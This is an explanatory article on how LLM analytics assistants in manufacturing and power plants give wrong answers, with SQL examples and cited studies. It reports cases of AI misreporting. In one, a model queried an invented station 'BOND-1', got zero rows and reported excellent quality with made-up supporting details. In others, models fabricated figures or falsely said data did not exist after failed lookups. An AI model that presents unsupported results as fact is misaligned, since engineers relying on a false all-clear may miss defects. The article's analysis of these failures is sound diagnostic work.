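# Wrong answers from AI data assistants in industry: how hallucinated queries and bad data become confident quality and maintenance conclusions

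## How a plant's data assistant turns a question into an answer

An analytics assistant is a program that answers plain-language questions about data from a factory, power plant or similar site. It connects the site's databases to a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. When someone types a question, the assistant fetches records and the model writes a few sentences about them. Manufacturers and power-plant operators have begun using these assistants for questions about production, quality and maintenance that used to need someone who could write database queries.

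Some of the assistant's answers are wrong, and the wording seldom shows it, because a model writes just as fluently when it has used records from the wrong machine. The mistake can enter at any of several steps, and a remedy that works at one step may be useless at another. It therefore helps to know what data a plant keeps and how the assistant turns a question into an answer.

### What a plant records, and who asks about it

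Most questions concern production records, sensor readings, work orders or non-conformance reports (NCRs). The manufacturing execution system (MES) is software that records orders, stations, inspections and defects during production. The historian is a database of time-stamped sensor readings, such as temperatures, pressures and valve positions. A work order requests or documents a maintenance job. An NCR records that a part or batch failed a requirement.

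*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes simulated factories, built at the industrial software company Siemens, whose rules show how production records are created. A production order creates a series of operations. Each operation starts only when the equipment is free, supplies have arrived, the upstream step is complete and a certified operator is available. An inspection follows, and a failed inspection produces a nonconformance report (NCR) with a code for the type of failure. From these records a plant can compute measures such as first-pass yield, the share of units that pass a step without rework.

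Real records are less tidy. Chethan describes a temperature sensor on a soldering line that has three names: TT-4201 for the process engineer, %IW64 in the machine controller's program, and ReflowZone4 in the MES. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) worked at IBM with data from 11 real chillers, which supply chilled water for cooling. Staff had written many of the maintenance work orders by hand, as free text with plenty of jargon, some gaps and no category. To make the orders countable, the researchers used an LLM and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the orders with them.

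Most people who ask questions about this data don't work with data as their main job. An operator wants to know what a line produced yesterday, a quality engineer which defects are rising, and a maintenance planner which jobs are overdue. Dashboards cover only the questions their designers anticipated. Kim, Moon and Cho's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI Agents for Legacy MES Data Analytics* describes a shoe midsole plant where any change to the MES dashboard needs the IT department and takes weeks to months. Operators there write their own queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An assistant that writes the SQL could save them that work.

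### One question, step by step

Suppose a quality engineer asks on a Wednesday, "How is the bonding station doing this week?" The plant resembles the aerospace line in Chethan's simulation, which has six stations labeled S1 to S6. Bonding is S4, between riveting and non-destructive testing.

The assistant first has to interpret the question, and "doing" doesn't specify a measure. It could mean output, first-pass yield, downtime or the number of defects, so the assistant must pick one, report several or ask the user. Zhou and Patel reduce the guesswork by requiring every request to name an asset, an intended action and a time frame, but few people on a shop floor talk that way. Details can also get lost inside the program. *Chatting with your ERP* (2025) tested an assistant for business-planning software in which one LLM-based component talked to the user and another wrote the SQL. The first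 component sometimes failed to pass on everything the user wanted.

The assistant then chooses which data to use, which limits what the answer can contain. NCRs record defects, the historian stores curing temperatures, and work orders show whether a repair is pending. If the assistant looks only at NCRs, a station that has been idle since Monday appears to be running without defects.

Then the assistant translates the names and dates in the question into values the database can use. It must change "the bonding station" to S4, because the database has no entry under the everyday name. It also needs start and end dates for "this week", which on a Wednesday could begin on Monday or seven days ago. A language model has no clock, so the surrounding program must supply the current date. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test suite for AI agents in industrial maintenance, includes a function that returns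 the current date and time.

The database now runs the query exactly as written. If the query breaks the rules of SQL or names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message. If the query asks for a station that does not exist, the database finds no matching records and returns zero rows, which is a normal result. Much of the trouble with these assistants starts from that difference. A wrong result that has no error message or other warning is called a silent error.

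The rows go back to the model as text. In Chethan's system they carry labels, so a figure of 42 comes with its station (S4), measure (throughput), unit (units per hour) and week. Without labels, the model has to infer what a number means.

Last, the model writes its summary. Suppose the rows list eight NCRs for S4 since Monday, six for voids in the bond line and two for surface contamination. The model can accurately report "Eight non-conformance reports since Monday, six of them for bond-line voids," but it would also need last week's count to conclude that quality at the bonding station is slipping. Depending on the screen's design, the engineer may see only this summary and not the query or the rows.

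### Three routes to the data

Assistants differ most in how much of the query the model writes. In text-to-SQL the model writes all of it. The program gives the model the question and a description of the tables, the model turns the question into SQL, and the program runs the result. For the bonding station the query might look like this, with illustrative table and column names:

```sql
SELECT failure_code, COUNT(*) AS reports
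FROM ncr
WHERE station_id = 'S4'
  AND opened_on >= '2026-11-30'
GROUP BY failure_code;
```

The query counts the NCRs opened for station S4 since Monday, 30 November, grouped by failure code. This route can handle any question that can be answered from the tables, including ones nobody anticipated. But the model chooses every table, column, filter and formula, and the query can still run when any of them is wrong. The assistant in *Chatting with your ERP* had difficulty selecting columns when the request was vague, and an expert had to write a description of the database by hand before it could work. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that progress depends less on model size than on how well the system ties the model to the actual tables and their contents, on feedback from running queries, and on clean data.

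With tool calls, engineers do more of the work in advance. They write and test a set of functions, the model chooses one and fills in its parameters, and the program runs it. Chethan's simulated plants have 12 such functions, for cycle time, first-pass yield, equipment downtime, supplier performance and so on. To request the bonding station's performance, the model supplies little more than a function name and the identifier S4. *AssetOpsBench* has a similar function that returns one asset's sensor history over a given time range. Engineers write the formula for first-pass yield once, so the model doesn't have to produce it for each question. The model can still choose the wrong function or fill in the wrong parameter, and it can offer only what the functions cover. Zhou and Patel's agent falls between the two approaches. Its model writes short Python programs that combine prepared functions,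 so it can do more but can also make more kinds of mistakes.

The third route uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores things by type, such as pumps and sensors, and the named relations between them. A graph might record that "bonding station" is another name for S4, that a certain curing oven belongs to S4, and that a certain sensor measures that oven. A query can follow those links from the station to its temperature readings even though the two databases share no names. The model may write the graph query itself, much as it would write SQL. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, do not let the model write graph queries. Their graph holds the control logic of a gas power plant, which is the network of signals and small calculations that runs the turbines. At one site, the graph has 221,406 nodes.

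In Fu and Gabriel's system, a sorting step first assigns each question to one of eight permitted types, such as tracing what drives a given signal. Simple phrase rules handle the questions they can, and an LLM sorts the rest. Ordinary software then looks up the names in the question and runs a fixed graph query. Finally, an LLM explains the result, and the user sees the retrieved part of the graph next to the explanation. The LLM cannot alter that graph, but Fu and Gabriel warn that its explanation may still contain errors.

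In practice the routes overlap, because a tool call often runs SQL underneath and may just as well query a graph.

### Four sources of a wrong answer

A hallucination is content that a language model generates and presents as fact without support. For assistants that work from retrieved material, researchers often test a narrower property called faithfulness. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as whether the retrieved context supports the claims in an answer. An analytics assistant needs a slightly wider test because its model can make a mistake before it retrieves anything. Both the query and the summary should be supported by the question, the site's own names and definitions, or the returned rows.

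People in industry often use "hallucination" for any wrong answer from an AI system. The answer to the bonding-station question can be wrong in at least four ways, with different causes.

- The model can invent a name. It supplies a station, part or failure code that sounds right and does not exist in the site's data, a fabricated identifier. In Chethan's simulated aerospace plant, a model queried a non-existent station "BOND-1", got no rows and reported excellent quality.
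- A valid query can answer a different question. S4 exists and the SQL is correct, but the query covers the past seven days when the engineer meant since Monday, or counts the reports that staff closed this week when she meant the ones they opened.
- The data can be faulty. The query is exactly right, but an inspector logged the bonding defects against S5, where testing revealed them, or a sensor has been stuck at one value since Sunday.
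- The summary can outrun its rows. The query correctly returns six bond-line voids, and the model adds that low curing temperature caused them, although it has seen no temperature readings.

A mis-grounded query is any query that does not correspond to what the user asked, whether it contains an invented name or only real ones. Each of the four sources can produce a silent error and lead to a false all-clear, a wrong conclusion that there is no defect, fault or need for action. In a plant, this is usually more harmful than a false alarm. The sources can also combine, as in the report on "BOND-1", which required both an invented name and a summary that read far too much into an empty table.

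Only the invented name and the overreaching summary are hallucinations in the strict sense, because nothing supported what the model produced. Chethan distinguishes the invented name from the more familiar hallucination, a false statement of fact. A reader can check a false statement but may never see a false parameter, which changes which data the system retrieves.

A valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked is better described as a misreading rather than a hallucination, and the user's wording often allowed it. Some errors could count as either, such as when a model makes up its own formula for first-pass yield at a site that has an official one. Faulty data involves no hallucination, because a careful human analyst who ran the same query on the same records would report the same wrong number.

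Published figures do not always reflect these distinctions. Kim and colleagues, who tested their assistant on the midsole plant's data, treat the failed runs as hallucinations. Yet one fix they propose is to reword the request, so that a user who wants a table of sizes by line also asks for the total production quantity of each size. This fixes an ambiguous question, and the model may not have invented anything. A "hallucination rate" from one experiment may therefore include errors that another experiment would leave out.

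### Assistants in use

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM-based agents in manufacturing, describes industrial use as at an early stage and often tied to predefined workflows. The documented cases fit that description.

Fu and Gabriel's system runs at two unnamed gas power plants. Both researchers work for GE Vernova, which developed the system and makes the plants' controllers. Engineers use the assistant to investigate alarms and trips (automatic emergency shutdowns). It can read the plant's alarm server and historian, but it cannot write to the control system or take any control action. Site rules prevent the installations from sending out usage data, and Fu and Gabriel give no estimate of accuracy in the field.

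Mercedes-Benz employees without technical training can query production data in plain language. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Mercedes-Benz redefines connected manufacturing with AI, data and MO360*, staff ask questions through Databricks Genie, a commercial assistant, and receive tables and charts. They can also copy the SQL, which lets anyone who reads SQL see the query the assistant ran. In a demonstration, an employee in Berlin and a colleague at the plant in Kecskemét, Hungary, used it to work on a paint problem. Mercedes-Benz's own *AI and humanoid robots* (2025) also describes AI agents that look for the causes of sudden quality deviations and suggest solutions. Neither account gives an error rate.

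BMW's Factory Genius, by contrast, works mainly as a search engine. Torka's *Just ask Factory Genius!* describes a maintenance assistant that searches equipment manuals, fault reports, quality data and shift logs, then summarises the best matches with links to the sources. An assistant like this can misreport a document, but it does not have to translate "the bonding station" into a database identifier before it can find anything.

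Assistants that also create work orders are harder to find outside vendors' announcements. Warehouse News' *Nulogy launch brings AI to the plant floor* (2026) reports that Nora, an assistant from the software company Nulogy, answers questions about production and downtime and can create maintenance orders, but the article covers a product launch, not results at a plant. In a case study on the chiller data, Zhou and Patel's agent recommends work orders based on alerts and past failures. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that gives AI agents failure knowledge from maintenance records, but it leaves drafting work orders to future work. When an assistant only answers questions, someone still has to decide to open a job, but if it creates the order itself, a wrong answer can send a technician to the wrong machine before anyone has looked at the rows.

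## Invented identifiers and the empty result read as good news

Chethan found the "BOND-1" error while developing an analytics assistant for a simulated plant, and described it in May 2026. Because the plant was simulated, Chethan could compare the assistant's answer with the true defect figures. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized, downloadable model far less capable than today's best. The assistant's twelve prepared functions accepted any text as a station identifier.

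A user typed, "Show me non-conformance trends for the bonding station." The model chose to look up NCRs, which was sensible, and then had to say for which station. It wrote BOND-1 instead of S4. The function inserted the invented name into its SQL and ran a query like this one (Chethan gives only the filter on the third line, and the rest is illustrative):

```sql
SELECT failure_code, COUNT(*) AS reports
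FROM ncr
WHERE station_id = 'BOND-1'
GROUP BY failure_code;
```

The database returned zero rows. The model treated the empty result as no recorded failures and reported that quality at bonding station S4 was excellent, but S4 had the highest NCR rate on the line that week.

The answer also seemed to come from someone who knew the process. It cited curing temperatures above the limit and referred to the aerospace industry's accreditation scheme for special processes, though neither detail could have come from an empty table. Nor could the data for its Pareto chart, which ranks failure types by frequency. Chethan does not explain where the chart's figures came from, or how they fitted with a finding of no non-conformances. A reader who noticed the contradiction would have had reason to check the query, but the answer's polish made that less likely.

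### Why the database raises no error

Before a database runs a query, it checks the table and column names against its catalogue, so it catches a column that does not exist. It does not check text in quotation marks this way. The filter only tests whether each row's station identifier equals the text BOND-1. No row passes, so the result is empty.

Databases have to allow empty results, because a search for overdue jobs should return nothing when no jobs are overdue. Many databases require every station named in an NCR to appear in the table of stations, but they check this when someone saves a record, not when someone searches. A search for a station that doesn't exist therefore returns an empty result rather than an error.

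The problem is even harder to notice in totals. A query that only counts NCRs at BOND-1 returns one row containing 0, just as it would for S4 after a week with no NCRs.

| What the query contains | What the database returns | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| A column that does not exist | An error message | The query needs correcting |
| A station that does not exist | Zero rows, or a count of 0 | Nothing about any station |
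| The right station, which has no NCRs | Zero rows, or a count of 0 | Nobody has recorded a defect there |
| A real station, but the wrong one | That station's rows | Nothing about the station in the question |

The second and third rows of the table look the same to the model and to the user. A fabricated identifier also spoils more of the answer than a false statement of fact. If the model wrongly states that the adhesive cures at 90°C, one sentence is wrong and an engineer may well catch it. But if it searches for the invented identifier BOND-1, everything it then writes about the station's defects is baseless.

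An extra lookup to check whether BOND-1 appears in the table of stations can tell an invented station from a clean one. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets out a method for specifying how business AI agents should behave, and it requires this kind of distinction. For each piece of evidence, the software must record whether it was found, the search worked but matched nothing, the lookup failed, or the evidence is out of date. An empty result from a working search counts as proof of absence only if the source covers what it should. If the inspectors at S4 write their reports on paper and enter them on Fridays, zero rows on a Wednesday prove very little, even when the identifier is correct.

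The same thing happened earlier outside manufacturing with QueryGPT, an assistant that writes SQL for staff at the ride-hailing company Uber. Khune, Busch and Johnson (2024) report in *QueryGPT* that it sometimes filtered trips by the status "Finished" when the data used "Completed", so the query ran successfully and returned nothing. Although a status is not an identifier, the mechanism is the same, and an assistant could make the same mistake in a maintenance system that codes closed jobs as COMP. Uber's engineers responded by recording whether the query for each test question ran and whether it returned any rows. QueryGPT also invented tables and columns, a problem the team had not fully solved, but those queries fail with a database error. QueryGPT gives users the SQL and an explanation of how it wrote the query, so they run it and see the empty table themselves, whereas Chethan's assistant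 drew a conclusion from the empty table for its users.

### How often the model made up a name

To measure the problem, Chethan simulated 30 days of production in each of six industries: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, automotive, electronics, food and beverages, and warehousing. The test had 72 questions, one for each of the twelve functions in each industry, written in shop-floor language ("What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?"). Qwen3-32B answered every question under two conditions. In one, it could enter any text as an identifier. In the other, it had to choose from a fixed list of that plant's valid values, with descriptions.

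| Condition | Fabricated identifier | Empty result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |
| Fixed list | 0 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

The fabrication rate with free text ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and in food and beverages. Each industry had only twelve questions, so differences of that size mean little. The quality and materials functions had the highest rate, 50%, which Chethan attributes to their specialised failure and supplier codes.

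A companion paper on the same simulator, Chethan's *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), sorts the 31 fabrications into three types:

- Eighteen were readable synonyms for a coded name, such as "CNC-Machining" for S1 or "Bonding-Station" for S4.
- Nine were generic factory names, such as "Line-1" or "Cell-3", that could belong to almost any plant.
- Four imitated the site's own codes. The model wrote "BOND-VOID-002" where the real failure code was BND-VOID-001, and "SUP-TORAY-02" where the real supplier code was SUP-CF-TORAY-01.

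Chethan considers the synonyms the most insidious because they suggest that the model understood the plant. The model did interpret the question correctly, though, and a simple table of alternative names would map "Bonding-Station" to S4. The imitated codes may be worse for anyone who checks queries by eye. An engineer who knows the line will notice that "Cell-3" is wrong, but BOND-VOID-002 looks like a code the plant would use.

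### Problems with the 43%

The published counts are inconsistent. The results table lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 fabrications, and *Template-as-Ontology* defines an empty result as a valid query that matched no data. But the same paper later attributes all 27 to fabricated identifiers. The first paper similarly reports that 27 of the 31 fabrications led to empty results and the other four to SQL errors.

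If the 27 are part of the 31, fabrications and correct answers account for only 45 of the 72 calls, and the other 27 have no reported outcome. If they are separate calls in which the model also invented a name, the fabrication rate is 58 out of 72, or 81%. Gaps in the data are unlikely to explain the empty results, because the same questions produced none when the model had the fixed list. The true fabrication rate in this experiment may therefore well be higher than 43%.

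The 14 correct answers also don't show that the model can work out an identifier from the question. Eleven came from functions that need no identifier, such as a summary of how fast engineering changes close. In the other three, the model reused an identifier from earlier in the conversation. Chethan had run all six industries in one session without clearing it, and a reused identifier could still work because a name like S1 is valid in more than one plant.

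With free text, the model could hardly have found the right identifier. It received the names and descriptions of the parameters but no list of valid identifiers, and nothing in the phrase "bonding station" points to S4. A new employee would not know either, but would ask someone or look it up. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the information it needs. Chethan considers this setup realistic, and it is for a site that installs an assistant and tells it nothing about the plant. The obvious precaution is to put the station names in the model's instructions. Chethan tested neither this nor giving the model worked examples or site documents to search.

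Chethan also wrote all 72 questions by adapting twelve patterns to six industries, and the model answered each question once per condition. The published margin of error, 32% to 55%, is calculated as if the questions were independent trials, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is unknown how the rate would change with different phrasing or a different model.

Newer models still invent codes, at least in medicine. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models in early 2026, on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to give each medical term a code from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. When they worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the edition they were meant to use. Short abbreviations from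 blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, caused the most trouble.

That rate does not apply to factories. SNOMED CT is a widely used vocabulary, so many of its codes were probably in the models' training data, whereas a plant's station list is usually private. A model that generates station identifiers without looking them up should do worse, unless it detects that it lacks the information and requests it.

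### What models do with zero rows

An invented name does harm only if the model then misreads the empty result, and models often read it correctly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, for exact values such as a bank balance or a stock level, and made the lookup return nothing usable. When the lookup reported success but returned no data, the model gave a false answer or a false excuse in 5% to 8% of cases, depending on its instructions. When the lookup reported an error, the model did so in 0% to about 1% of cases.

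Models are probably more likely to mistake an empty result for an answer when the question is about quality than they were in this test, so the BOND-1 report may be less of an unlucky case than these results suggest. Nobody would read "no rows" as a bank balance, but it is easily read as "no defects", which is a plausible answer to a question about defects and the one everybody hopes for.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the BOND-1 situation by using live commercial data services. On one service that finds people by job, a search for the seniority level `vp` returned 28,417 people, but the same search with `vice_president` returned no people and no error. The researchers gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led into such traps. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it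 did, and in another 12% they made up a figure. Most of the researchers work for Monid, whose product connected the models to these services, and the study favours the kind of machine-readable description that Monid publishes. But the individual calls are public, so others can check them.

How much an error message helps is less certain. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models longer tasks with files and databases and tampered with one lookup in each. Of the runs where that lookup returned a valid but empty result, 19.8% ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 16.0% where it returned an explicit refusal. This gap is far smaller than the one Sethi and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the four models included Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that fabricated in a third of its runs even after an explicit refusal. Both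 experiments still suggest that a model is more likely to respond that it has no answer if the software reports that the lookup failed.

Some text-to-SQL systems treat every empty result as suspect. *MCI-SQL* (2026) has the model check whether its filter values match the format in the database, search for similar values and try again. *LLMSQL* (2025) supports this caution. It re-examined WikiSQL, a well-known set of test questions with reference queries, and found that 49.25% of the queries returned nothing, some only because the query and the table were capitalized differently.

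*Memo-SQL* (2026), by contrast, criticises a rival system for discarding any candidate query that returns no rows, because correct queries often return none. This objection matters more in a factory, where zero defects is the goal. An assistant that kept loosening its filter until some rows appeared could report another station's defects as S4's.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Checking the identifier before the query runs avoids that dilemma. Chethan proposes a contract of three operations between the model and the data. The contract relies on a file for each plant that defines things such as its stations, products and failure codes.

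The first operation, *resolve*, looks up each identifier in that file. If BOND-1 is not there, the query never reaches the database, and the model receives an error that lists the valid stations. It can then try again with S4. Next, *contextualize* collects from the file that S4 is the bonding station, which failure codes and standards apply to it, and which station comes next. Finally, *annotate* attaches this context and the file's version to the result, so that later readers can see which definitions produced it. Chethan also limits the assistant to three rounds of function calls per question, which stops it from trying one name after another indefinitely. The assistant averaged eleven calls per question without the limit and four with it.

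*Resolve* turns a silent error into an error message. The software can also show the model the valid values from the start, as in the condition that produced 72 correct answers. Li and colleagues tested the same change on a live service. When a parameter's description gave only a few examples of accepted values, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed. Of 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services, only 7.5% had such a list.

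Chethan correctly argues that a fixed list reduces fabrication to zero with any model, because the platform rejects everything else. But this guarantees only that the name exists. A bare list of S1 to S6 doesn't show that bonding is S4. A model that picked S3 would receive real defects from the riveting station and report them as bonding defects, with no empty table to warn the user. The model in the experiment chose correctly every time, but its list came with descriptions. Chethan concedes that the test did not separate the effect of the list from that of the surrounding context.

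Born and colleagues also ran a version of the medical test in which software searched SNOMED CT for the five closest candidates and the model picked one. Two of the models invented only one code each and GPT-5.2 invented none, yet only 16% to 20% of the answers matched the reference. The models' choices may not explain every mismatch, since the right code may not have been among the five. The reference also came partly from software sold by Emtelligent, where most of the researchers work, so a reasonable answer could count as wrong.

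Models may also choose less accurately from longer lists. Chethan's simulated plants have six stations, or fourteen for the beverage plant, while a real site can have thousands of pieces of equipment. Chethan states that models choose just as accurately from longer lists but didn't test any. In *RGFC*, Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) lengthened the list of functions a model could choose from, and the share of calls that passed all their checks fell from about 64% to between 9% and 24%. They tested only very small models, and choosing a function is a different task from choosing a station, so a leading model might do much better at choosing stations. A large site should still test this before relying on a list of 3,000 tags.

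Lists also go out of date. When Chethan switched the simulator from the aerospace plant to the pharmaceutical one, the software kept the old list of failure codes in memory and rejected three valid new ones. Someone will notice a rejected code, but an outdated station list could have done more harm because both plants number their stations S1 to S6. S4 means bonding in the aerospace plant and tablet compression in the pharmaceutical one, so an old description attached to a valid identifier would have passed every check. The contract therefore requires all lookups in a session to use the same version of the definitions.

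The soldering-line sensor with three names is the hardest case for a fixed list of valid names. TT-4201, %IW64 and ReflowZone4 all exist, so a model that uses any of them has not invented an identifier. But if the historian stores the readings under TT-4201 and the model queries it for ReflowZone4, the name in the MES, the query returns zero rows, just as the MES query for BOND-1 did. A list of every valid name on the site would not catch this error. The software needs a separate list for each database, or a record that the three names belong to one sensor.

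Chethan's contract requires such a record, which was easy to provide in plants that Chethan had designed. Each plant's file took four to eight hours to write, plus one to three days of research into the industry. In an older factory with undocumented controller variables and tags inherited from several generations of equipment, someone must first find out which names refer to the same thing. Chethan describes that as a different and often harder project.

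## Queries that run but answer a different question

If the assistant has to choose its station from a list, BOND-1 never reaches the database. But a valid SQL query can use only real tables, columns and stations and still return a number that answers a different question. This is a silent semantic error. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) calls it "silent hallucination" and describes it as arguably more dangerous than a visible error, because users who never see the SQL trust the result.

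### One week, three yields

Suppose 100 units went through the bonding station last week. Ninety passed inspection the first time and ten failed. Inspectors logged 25 defect records for those ten, since one unit can have several faults. After rework, eight of the ten passed. The database has one table with a row for each unit and another with a row for each defect record.

A quality engineer asks for the first-pass yield. The correct query counts the units that passed the first time and divides by the number of all units. (The filters for station and week would be the same in all three queries below, so they don't appear.)

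```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(CASE WHEN first_result = 'PASS' THEN 1 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM units;
```

It returns 90%. Now suppose the engineer also asks which defects caused the failures. The model needs the defects table for that, and it may try to answer both parts from one joined table:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(CASE WHEN u.first_result = 'PASS' THEN 1 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM units u
LEFT JOIN defects d ON d.unit_id = u.unit_id;
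```

The join pairs each unit with each of its defect records. The 90 good units have no defects and keep one row each, but the ten failed units take up 25 rows. The query divides 90 by 115 and returns 78.3%.

The third query differs from the correct one only in the column it reads:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(CASE WHEN final_result = 'PASS' THEN 1 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM units;
```

The query counts every unit that eventually passed, including the reworked ones, and returns 98%. This is the final yield, which is a valid measure, but it leaves out eight of the ten failures the engineer wanted to know about.

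All three results are believable. An inner join would have been an easier mistake to spot, because it drops the units without defects and would return a yield of 0%. The careless join can also create a false trend. If inspectors began to log faults in more detail and the same ten units had 40 records, the query would return 69.2% even though no more units had failed.

### Other ways to get a valid query wrong

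A query can also calculate at the wrong level. If the station passed 5 of 10 units on Monday and 85 of 90 on Tuesday, the yield for both days together is 90%, but the average of the two daily yields is 72.2%, because Monday's ten units count as much as Tuesday's ninety. Similarly, if 200 kg of adhesive sits on the shelf for five days, a query that adds up the daily stock counts reports 1,000 kg. Rumiantsau and Fokeev give the rule that inventory means the latest count, not a sum over time, as an example of what a data team has to write down because the table doesn't show it.

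Missing filters are harder to spot because the error is an omission. The table of units may include trial parts, cancelled orders or units that the station processed twice. The plant's official figure may exclude these, but the column names don't indicate that the model's query should too.

Time windows are easiest to get wrong for night shifts. If the night shift runs from 22:00 to 06:00, a filter on Tuesday's date returns the last six hours of Monday's shift and the first two of Tuesday's. If the database stores times in UTC and the plant is in Germany, every window is off by another hour or two. Rankings can also mislead. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of a request for the top product that the model answers by keeping only the first row, which drops any product tied for first place. The same query for the most frequent defect would omit any other defect that occurred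 equally often.

### "SQL does not hallucinate"

One argument for trusting text-to-SQL is that SQL does not hallucinate. According to this argument, the figures in an answer come from database rows rather than the model's memory, and the database returns an error if the model gets a name wrong, so users can trust any answer that comes back.

The 78.3% yield for the bonding station came from a query, so anyone can rerun the query, get the same number, and find the faulty join. A chatbot without access to the database could only have made up a yield, leaving no query to debug.

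The first premise is therefore true, as far as the figures go. The 90%, the 78.3% and the 98% all came from the records of the same 100 units. But using real rows only ensures that the database calculates from real records. The query still determines which rows it uses and what it calculates.

The second premise is true of tables and columns, but not of values in a filter, as BOND-1 showed. It also doesn't cover a query that uses the wrong name when that name exists in the database. *An LLM-based Question Answering System over Relational Databases via Text-to-SQL*, a master's thesis (Jeong, 2026), shows how much this matters, using a week of sensor data from a battery plant. The data was in one table of 69 columns, with names such as REGION_01_TEMPERATURE_PV and REGION_01_DIFF_PRESSURE_UPPER. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, wrote queries for 94 synthetic questions. The database ran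 97.9% of them, but only 38.3% returned the right result. On 20 questions based on an industrial partner's requirements, 95% of the queries ran and 30% returned the right result.

Queries that failed to run most often referred to a column that did not exist. Two smaller models made this mistake, but GPT-4.1 never did. Jeong's program sent each error message back to the model so it could try again, and GPT-4.1 fixed all its failed queries on the first retry. But a query that reads the wrong region's temperature still runs, so there is no error message to send back. Jeong attributes the wrong results mainly to the choice between similar columns. This is an inference from the gap between the two percentages, because the thesis counts errors only in queries that failed to run. The inference is plausible, since GPT-4.1's score on the 20 questions rose from 30% to 65% when Jeong rearranged the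 data into a few small linked tables of hourly values.

*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) also found that self-correction did not fix semantic errors, even with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. The database never receives the engineer's question, so it cannot check whether the query answers it.

### What SQL validation covers

Automatic validation before the query runs misses similar errors. Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, measured this on a synthetic database for a drug plant, with seven tables of batch, production and cleaning records. They wrote 60 questions with reference queries and gave the questions to four small models that run on a laptop, which suits drug makers who cannot send batch records to an outside service.

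The validation step checks the query without running it. The query must be a SELECT statement, which only reads data, must contain no command that changes anything, and must use only the tables allowed for that topic. Llama 3.1 8B's queries passed for 56 of the 60 questions (93%), Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B's for 53 (88%), and Mistral 7B's for 15. None of the queries from Meditron 7B, a model trained on medical text, passed.

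The researchers measured each query's correctness by its overlap with a reference query, which is the number of rows that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference returns ten failed units and the model's query returns eight of them plus four others, the results share 8 of 14 distinct rows, an overlap of 0.57. The average overlap was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

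A row counts as shared only if every value in it matches, so one extra column can reduce a useful answer's score to zero. An overlap of 0.30 therefore does not mean that 30% of the answers were right. When the answer is a single figure, the score is all or nothing, so 78.3% against 90% scores zero. According to Bhetwal and colleagues, a date range that is off by one day can easily bring the score down to between 0.15 and 0.35. The measure can also be too generous, because two empty results count as a perfect match. Meditron produced no valid queries but still scored 0.017, equivalent to one perfect match in 60 questions, presumably because one reference query returned no rows.

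It is also unclear what a typical answer looked like. Bhetwal and colleagues write in one place that valid queries with no overlap were rare (under 5%), and in another that the scores include many zeros. Most answers were partly right if the first statement is correct, but if the second is, many were useless and a few good ones raised the average.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the same person designed the database and wrote the reference queries, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two measures. All three queries for yield would have passed the validation. Bhetwal and colleagues also calculate a "hallucination rate" as the share of queries that fail validation, which is 6.7% for Llama, so the careless join would not count as a hallucination.

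Companies make the same substitution in practice. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that an engineer spent four months building for a large enterprise. The acceptance test required a minimum score on a public benchmark, a fast response, and no more than 10 failures on 100 of the customer's own questions, but a query counted as a failure only if it did not compile. Six queries failed, and the test did not check whether the other 94 answered their questions.

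### A right result for the wrong reason

Researchers mostly use a better measure called execution accuracy, the share of generated queries whose result matches that of a reference query on a test database. It would catch the incorrect join in the example, because the query returns 78.3% instead of 90%. But if the test database covered a week in which each of the ten failed units had exactly one defect record, the join would produce 100 rows and the query would return the correct 90%. The query would pass the test, then return a wrong figure in the first week when a unit had two defect records.

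Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) call this silent divergence in *ESQ-Bench*. They define a silently divergent query as one that matches the reference result on the test database and also meets one of two conditions. The first is that its result equals that of a "distractor", a plausible wrong query that the researchers prepared for the question. The second is that it breaks an explicit requirement of the question on a second database, with data chosen to test that requirement. Such data could include a week with two faults on one unit.

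The second condition is a good test. The first is odd, because a query can match both the reference and the distractor only if those two return the same result, and then even the reference query would count as divergent. The first condition actually detects test data that can't be used to distinguish a right query from a wrong one.

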